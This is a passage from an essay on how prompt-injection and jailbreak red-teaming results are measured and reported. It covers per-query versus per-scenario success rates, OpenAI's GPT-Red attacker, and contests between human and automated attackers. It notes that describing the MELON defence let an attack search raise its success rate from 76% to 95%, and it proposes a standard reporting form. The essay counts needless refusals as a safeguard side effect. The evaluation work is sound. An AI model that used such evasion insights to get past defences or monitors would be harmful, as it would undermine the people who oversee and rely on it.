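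The replay tested GPT-5.6 with old attacks from attackers who were new to it. The set's earlier successes were against models from 2025, and their writers had no chance to adjust them to GPT-5.6. The judge recorded one success, but this was a grading error. The result is better than Claude Opus 4.5's 97.5%, though OpenAI used only attacks that involved calls to software functions, so the two sets may differ. Claude Opus 4.5 also did very well on this kind of test but remained vulnerable to live attackers.

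The lowest figures in the table, just over 50%, come from tests for which OpenAI selected attacks that had worked before, so they don't mean that half of ordinary attacks succeed. Some of the scenarios were also ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which kept any model from a perfect score. The tests are still useful because they leave room for a better model to score higher than a good one, which isn't possible once the good model scores 100%.

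None of the four tests uses an adaptive attacker other than GPT-Red against GPT-5.6. That kind of attacker, shown in the bottom row of the grid, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 11% to 81%.

#### Reading a rate per query

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the success rate in its GPT-Red tests as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the target. Every draft the attacker tries counts as a query, so an attacker that broke every scenario on its 25th query and then stopped would have a success rate of 4%.

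The rate does set a limit on how many scenarios the attacker broke, because each broken scenario requires at least one success. If the attacker makes *k* queries in each scenario and a share *r* of all queries succeed, then

share of scenarios broken ≤ *k* × *r*.

For direct injections, *r* is 0.05%, so an attacker with 100 queries per scenario broke at most 5% of the scenarios, which is a strong result. For the rerun of the competition, a rate of 4% with 25 queries per scenario would be consistent with the attacker breaking any share of the scenarios up to 100%. The rate for GPT-5.6 was somewhat lower than 4% and had fallen steadily since GPT-5.3, so the model has clearly improved against this attacker. But the rate does not measure the share of scenarios that GPT-Red can break.

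#### Indirect injections and outside testers

The system card also reports tests with known indirect injections. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, resisted all the injections that arrived through connected services such as email. On a stronger set aimed at web search and function calls, Sol resisted 91.0%, compared with 94.6% for Terra, a smaller and cheaper GPT-5.6 model, and 42.3% for GPT-5.1.

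The 9% failure rate on stored attacks is far higher than the 0.05% on new ones from GPT-Red. The tests cover different routes into the model, and the route with the higher rate matters more for developers of agents, because agents spend much of their time reading material from strangers. The gap persists in a later model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 finding that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The model therefore failed on indirect injections nearly 300 times as often as on direct ones.

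According to the card, expert humans and external testers looked for gaps in the safeguards. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. However, the card's section on prompt injection describes only the known attacks and GPT-Red.

In August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, into ChatGPT. OpenAI's accompanying document, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives only one injection result for Sol, which resisted every known attack through connected services. The three earlier models in the same table scored between 99.8% and 100%, so this test could hardly have shown an improvement or a modest decline. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, to match most ChatGPT use, whereas Wallace and colleagues had tested GPT-5.6 at roughly high reasoning.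 The earlier GPT-Red figures may therefore not apply to the August versions.

### Comparing people with machines

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the competition's scenarios against GPT-5.1, while people succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red and the people weren't doing quite the same task, so these rates don't establish that GPT-Red is about six times as good.

GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.1 and revise them. When Wallace and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to write a single attack without any access to the target, it did about as well as the people. With the same kind of access as GPT-Red, GPT-5.5 did much better, though not as well as GPT-Red. Access therefore explains part of the 71-point gap, and GPT-Red's training explains some of the rest.

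The competitors had access too, since they saw how the agent responded to every attempt. The difference may lie in what the 13% measures. OpenAI's announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, while the paper calls it an average attack success rate. Competitors as a group broke every model in at least 35% of its scenarios, so 13% is unlikely to be the share they could break together. It is more likely to be the average success rate of individual human-written attacks on GPT-5.1. Many of those attacks may have been written by people who were working on another model at the time, whereas GPT-Red tuned its attacks to GPT-5.1.

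Nasr and colleagues got the opposite result with a different attacker. They compared their automated search with the participants in a contest they ran, which had more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Comparing the search with the whole group of people favours the people, because the search had one run per scenario while up to several hundred people tried each one independently. Even if each person had only a small chance of success, it could be nearly certain that at least one would succeed. Comparing the search with individuals is fairer. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

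Success per attempt is an even poorer way to compare people with programs, because most attempts in an open contest may come from beginners or from people repeatedly submitting the same attack. In one scenario of the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 28.8% of attempts succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 43.7% succeeded after the organisers added the Spotlighting defence. Spotlighting probably didn't make the attacks easier. The defended and undefended challenges may have drawn different people, and the scoring rewarded short attacks, so anyone who found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

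The measured success rate also depends on which attempts the tester counts. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but 12.8% of the attacks that people chose to submit did. The success rates of an automated attacker's drafts and final attacks can differ just as much, so a tester comparing two attackers should count drafts for both or for neither.

A fair comparison would give people and the program the same target, scenarios and feedback. It would compare one person with one run of the program, and a team with as many independent runs as it has members. It would also chart results separately by queries, hours and money, because a person may spend an hour thinking about an attack that a program finds by trial and error in a minute.

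The results from 2025 and 2026 also come from different generations of attacker. GPT-Red is newer than the search that lost to people in 2025 and, unlike that search, was trained specifically to attack. Automated attackers are probably now better than most individual people at the tasks in these contests, but that doesn't establish whether they are better at inventing new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among those their search tried, whereas GPT-Red independently found the attack that imitates a model's reasoning.

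### When a test makes a product look too weak

A test can also make a product look more vulnerable than it is. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 without the safeguards a real product would have, and Wallace and colleagues point out that this makes the success rates higher than real attackers would achieve. In a real product, a filter might catch some attacks, and the user might be asked to confirm a payment before the agent makes it.

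The attacker may also know more than an outsider would. GPT-Red, for example, often has access to the probabilities of the target's words. In the 2025 competition, participants could read the whole conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. A real attacker who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know what the user has asked for or which tools the agent has.

For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack. The bound holds for attackers no more skilled than the participants, but it can't hold for every attacker, because GPT-Red's attacks later did far better than the human ones against GPT-5.1 in the same kind of scenario. The rules also restricted each attack to one place and one turn, limits that a real attacker might ignore.

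Testers can measure how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. The defence MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material itself probably caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. Against an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON. When the researchers added a description of MELON, the search produced instructions that applied only to the real request, and its success rate rose to 95%.

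The filter tests support the same conclusion. The automated search received each filter's confidence score, which an outsider wouldn't normally see. The human competitors had less feedback but still produced hundreds of successful attacks against the filters.

A developer can separate these effects by changing one condition at a time. Suppose an attacker with full access breaks 40% of scenarios against the model alone and 15% when the product's safeguards are on. If the attacker then sees only what a customer would see, it breaks 5%. The safeguards account for the drop from 40% to 15%, and the attacker's reduced access accounts for the drop from 15% to 5%. The 5% is the best estimate of today's risk from an outsider with the same skill and budget, but the 15% is safer for planning because details of a defence leak and attackers can learn about a product by using it.

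An attacker may not need privileged access to the product itself. GPT-Red developed its attack on OpenAI's vending-machine agent in a simulation, where it had access to the agent's tool calls.

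## What a report of a discovery rate should contain

OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red are hard to interpret unless the reader knows how many queries it made per scenario, whether the target had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and which safeguards were running. Readers need similar information about any published rate, and a developer can provide it by publishing a completed standard form with the rate.

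### The form

The form draws on the elements that Chouldechova and colleagues use to define what an attack success rate estimates. They also note that people may develop an attack on one system, with one set of requests and one judge, and then test it with others. A report should therefore describe both stages.

| Line | What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker wants, knows, controls and may spend, and what counts as success | Some successes are impossible for a real attacker |
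| Target | Exact version, settings and safeguards | A product and the bare model inside it can have very different rates |
| Attacker | Who or what wrote the attacks, and any base model, data or developer shared with the target | Related attackers and targets may have the same blind spots |
| Training overlap | Whether the defence trained on attacks from this attacker or its predecessors | Training can lower this attacker's rate far more than the real risk |
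| Budget | Target queries and at least one other unit, such as money or tokens | The better attacker by one unit may be the worse by another |
| Stopping rule | When the search of each scenario ends | Stopping at the first success hides other weaknesses |
| Judge | Shares of real successes missed and of failures wrongly flagged, measured on this target | When attacks rarely succeed, false successes can outnumber real ones |
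| Distinctness | The rule for counting two successes as one weakness | Finer categories give a higher count |
| Curve | Share of scenarios broken at several budgets, with intervals | Targets that look equal after one attempt may differ after 100 |
| Held-out attackers | The same results for attackers that had no part in training | The usual attacker can't reveal attacks that it never writes |
| Side effects | Needless refusals, and ordinary tasks completed | An assistant that refuses everything is very hard to attack |

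The target line of a report has become harder to fill in because a product can contain more than one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with Fable carrying extra safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. When these safeguards are triggered, another model may answer. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on that fallback model. A success rate for "Fable 5.1" may therefore describe the weaknesses of a different model, and a developer who wanted to lower it would have to know which model to fix.

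A report should also include the side effects of safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. paddo attributes the gap to the same safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

An older model provides a good example of the curve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The first figure alone would have been a poor guide to the other two, which would have been 38% and 99% if every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance.

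A tester can fill in every line of the form accurately and still publish a useless rate, because the test itself is bad. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, imagine a tester who defines an undesirable reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus".

### An invented test

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that handles office email. It tests the assistant with two attack generators, first on the bare model and then on the full product. Its form might look like this:

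| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker controls one email and wants the assistant to send a private file outside the company. In the test, the attacker can see what the assistant did, which a real outsider could not |
| Target | Version 3.2 at its default settings. The full product adds an email filter and asks the user before sending files outside |
| Attackers | The company's own generator, built on the same base model as the assistant, and an outside firm's generator, built on another family of models |
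| Training overlap | Version 3.2 trained on the company generator's attacks and on none of the outside firm's |
| Budget | 50 queries in each of 200 scenarios, or 10,000 for each attacker and configuration. Each set of 10,000 cost $400 for the company's generator and $2,600 for the outside one |
| Stopping rule | Each attacker uses all 50 queries, even after a success |
| Judge | A language model that caught 96 of 100 known successes. People read every attempt it flagged and removed the false ones |
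| Distinctness | Attacks that one narrow fix stops count as one weakness. Against the bare model, the company's generator found four and the outside one nine, with three in common |
| Side effects | Of 500 ordinary tasks, the bare model completed 455 and needlessly refused 10. The full product completed 415 and needlessly refused or blocked 45 |

The curve and the held-out attacker take up a second table. It gives the share of the 200 scenarios that each attacker had broken, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets:

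| Attacker and target | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's generator, bare model | 0.5% (0.1 to 2.8) | 3.5% (1.7 to 7.0) | 8.0% (5.0 to 12.6) |
| Outside generator, bare model | 3.0% (1.4 to 6.4) | 15.5% (11.1 to 21.2) | 31.0% (25.0 to 37.7) |
| Company's generator, full product | 0% (0 to 1.9) | 0.5% (0.1 to 2.8) | 1.0% (0.3 to 3.6) |
| Outside generator, full product | 0.5% (0.1 to 2.8) | 2.5% (1.1 to 5.7) | 7.0% (4.2 to 11.4) |

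Against the bare model, the company's generator found 0.4 distinct weaknesses per 1,000 queries, and the outside generator found 0.9. But the company's generator cost less per weakness found, at $100 compared with $289. The company should probably pay for both, since the outside generator found six weaknesses that its own had missed.

The share of successful attacks that the judge catches is also uncertain. It was measured on only 100 known successes, which gives an interval of about 90% to 98%. Because the judge misses some successes, the true rates are probably a little higher than those in the table. They could be much higher if real attacks succeed in ways that the 100 known ones did not include.

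### Two honest reports of the same results

The company's generator succeeded in 2 of its 10,000 attempts against the full product, so the company could announce that its automated attacker "succeeded in 0.02% of attempts". A critic reading the same form could write that an independent attacker "took over the assistant in 31% of scenarios". Both statements are true, though the second figure is more than 1,500 times the first.

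The company's statement leaves out that the assistant had trained on this attacker's output and that an unfamiliar attacker did much better. It also gives the rate per attempt, which makes the number small. A customer who relied on the statement would underestimate the danger and wouldn't learn that the safeguards had raised needless refusals from 2% to 9% of ordinary tasks.

The critic leaves out the filter, the confirmation step and the 50 tries per scenario. A customer might then reject the product, even though a single email from the same attacker would have hijacked it in only 0.5% of scenarios.

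For a customer worried about a persistent attacker, the most useful single figure is probably 7%, the outside generator's result against the full product. Even that was measured with more feedback than an outsider would get. The company's engineers also have reason to care about the 31%, because it shows how much they depend on safeguards that somebody may learn to evade.

### What developers publish

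Developers report most of their red-teaming results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. VentureBeat compared the disclosures for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Anthropic gave a success rate for each kind of product or task through which an attack could arrive, and these rates ranged from 0% to 78.6%. It also showed how the rates changed between one attempt and 200, and with safeguards on and off. OpenAI published only benchmark scores, and Google published only relative improvements.

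A relative improvement is the least informative of these. A halved success rate could have fallen from 80% to 40% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, and these two drops would justify very different decisions.

OpenAI has since published more. In August 2026, it added GPT-Red's results to the GPT-5.6 card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, so the largest model did slightly worse than the two cheaper ones. For Anthropic's models, Digital Applied (2026), an agency's review of the Claude Fable 5 card, and The Decoder, writing about Claude Opus 5, give comparable figures:

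| Model and test | Reported rate | Attempts allowed | Attacker | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, injections in coding | 0.41% | 200 per scenario | An adaptive attacker | Whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 2.0% | 15 | Gray Swan's benchmark attacks | How the rate grows beyond 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injections | 3.77% of queries | The definition sets no number | GPT-Red, which also helped train the target | The share of scenarios broken, and the result for an unrelated adaptive attacker |
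| Gemini 3 | Relative improvement only | Not published | Outside testers included the UK AI Security Institute and the company Dreadnode | The rate itself |

Fable 5's rate of 0.41% is the lowest in the table, but its meaning depends on whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, an attacker with 200 attempts at each scenario could have broken up to 82% of the scenarios. If it is a share of scenarios, the attacker broke about one in 244. Fable 5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8, whose rate was 2.09%, in either case, but a reader can't tell whether the improvement was from poor to good or from good to excellent.

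A report should include a confidence interval even when the discovery rate is zero. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 2.9%, so the result is compatible with the 2.0% rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. The browser scenarios also differ from the benchmark's, and a browser agent may have safeguards that the benchmark doesn't test.

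Judges get less attention than attackers. *Gray Swan*, a set of notes on the testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the security company and Anthropic found grading errors in a benchmark of 19 scenarios and corrected the published numbers. This helps, but a reader also needs an estimate of the remaining errors. In its jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI varied the attacker's budget and warned that results would be less stable at high budgets, where both the model and the judge have to be robust in every scenario. It called the results "directional rather than definitive".

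Another part of the same card handles error better. To predict how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break content rules in normal use, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write the last reply. The forecast for harassment was 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI then checked the method by using it on GPT-5.5 and comparing the predicted rates with the actual ones, which typically differed by a factor of 1.2. The forecast has a clear denominator, a known population of requests, and a measured error. But it covers ordinary users, and a determined attacker behaves differently.

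Later releases show how much the rates depend on exactly which model and safeguards were tested. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two November models as one underlying model with different safeguards, so a result for one does not automatically apply to the other. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI noticed that those two models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and responded by changing which high-risk requests they refuse. Such a change can lower the attack success rate without making the model better at recognising an attack, so a reader would need the rate of needless refusals before and after to judge it. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported both that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and that it refused fewer harmless ones.

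### What public guidance asks for

Guidance on red-teaming tends to be specific about process but vague about the discovery rate. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) on October 20. The manual has eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation, and OWASP says it emphasises "reproducible findings" and "measurable outcomes". A tester could satisfy both aims with almost any denominator. In the invented test, the company's 0.02% and the critic's 31% are both measurable and reproducible.

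The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories that develop the most capable models to make their evaluations valid and reproducible and, in many cases, to bring in independent evaluators. A test whose judge makes large unmeasured errors would not meet these standards. But the Code lets developers decide what to count in an attack success rate and what to divide the count by.

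US guidance comes closer to a definition. NIST warns that results become outdated, which supports reporting the exact version tested and when the test took place. A developer who followed CAISI's advice to repeat attempts and separate results by goal would publish several points on a curve instead of one average, but would still choose the attacker and the maximum number of attempts.

A regulator could close much of the gap by requiring developers to report the share of scenarios broken after two fixed numbers of attempts, such as one and 100, for at least one attacker that had no part in training. It would not need to prescribe the scenarios, since a coding agent and a medical chatbot need different ones. Readers could then easily track the results for one product, but comparing products would still be hard.

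### The costs of disclosure

Publishing all this can help attackers. They can use a list of success rates by surface to decide where to start, and they can strengthen an attack if they know about the defence, as Nasr and colleagues found with MELON. The form limits this danger because it doesn't require the text of any attack or the design of any filter. "A false claim of authority in an email" is enough to identify a class of weakness, and most attackers will already have thought of it. A new class with no known fix is a harder case, since a skilled reader could rebuild the attack from even a brief description.

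Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some parts of the report than others. A developer loses little by disclosing that the defence was trained on the attacker's output. Costs and token counts reveal more, because a competitor could use them to estimate how the developer built its attacker. Companies are still deciding what to withhold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists the scope of its redactions among the subjects on which the company's safety policy had changed since the previous report.

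Developers have an incentive to optimise any number that customers and regulators watch. OpenAI says it built GPT-Red partly because its latest models already scored too well on commonly used robustness tests for the tests to be useful. Better models explain part of this, but a developer can also raise the score by training against attacks like those in a well-known test. A rate per attempt is especially easy to improve. If the company in the invented test let its generator make another 10,000 hopeless attempts, the published rate would halve without any change to the assistant.

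#### Auditors and delays

One partial remedy is to give an outside auditor the whole form and publish a shorter version. The auditor can confirm that the omitted lines don't change the conclusion. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what an outside auditor can find. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested several variants of the model with different safeguards. An early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when the separate biological classifiers were switched off. All the variants with full production safeguards refused these requests, so testing only the finished product would have missed the early variant's weakness.

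After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test. That is a real improvement, but the test had helped direct the fix, so it was no longer held out. Testing the variant on new requests of the same kind would give better evidence of how far the fix extends.

SecureBio also had little time. It got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Its public summary followed on December 2. An auditor who depends on the developer for access, time and future work may hesitate to publish a damaging result. Some ties are hard to avoid, since the people who understand these systems often work for the companies that make them. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from the US and British government institutes.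 A report should name such ties on the attacker line.

Delayed publication addresses the danger to users more directly. A developer can publish the rates and broad classes of weakness at release, then add the details once a fix is in place. The developer should set a deadline in advance for publishing the details, or a hard-to-fix weakness could stay secret indefinitely.

To reduce the temptation to aim for a good published number, the developer can regularly replace the held-out attacker and keep the next one away from the people who train the defence. It can also give the auditor the form before the test begins, complete except for the results. The company in the invented example would then have had to choose between attempts and scenarios before it knew which would look better.
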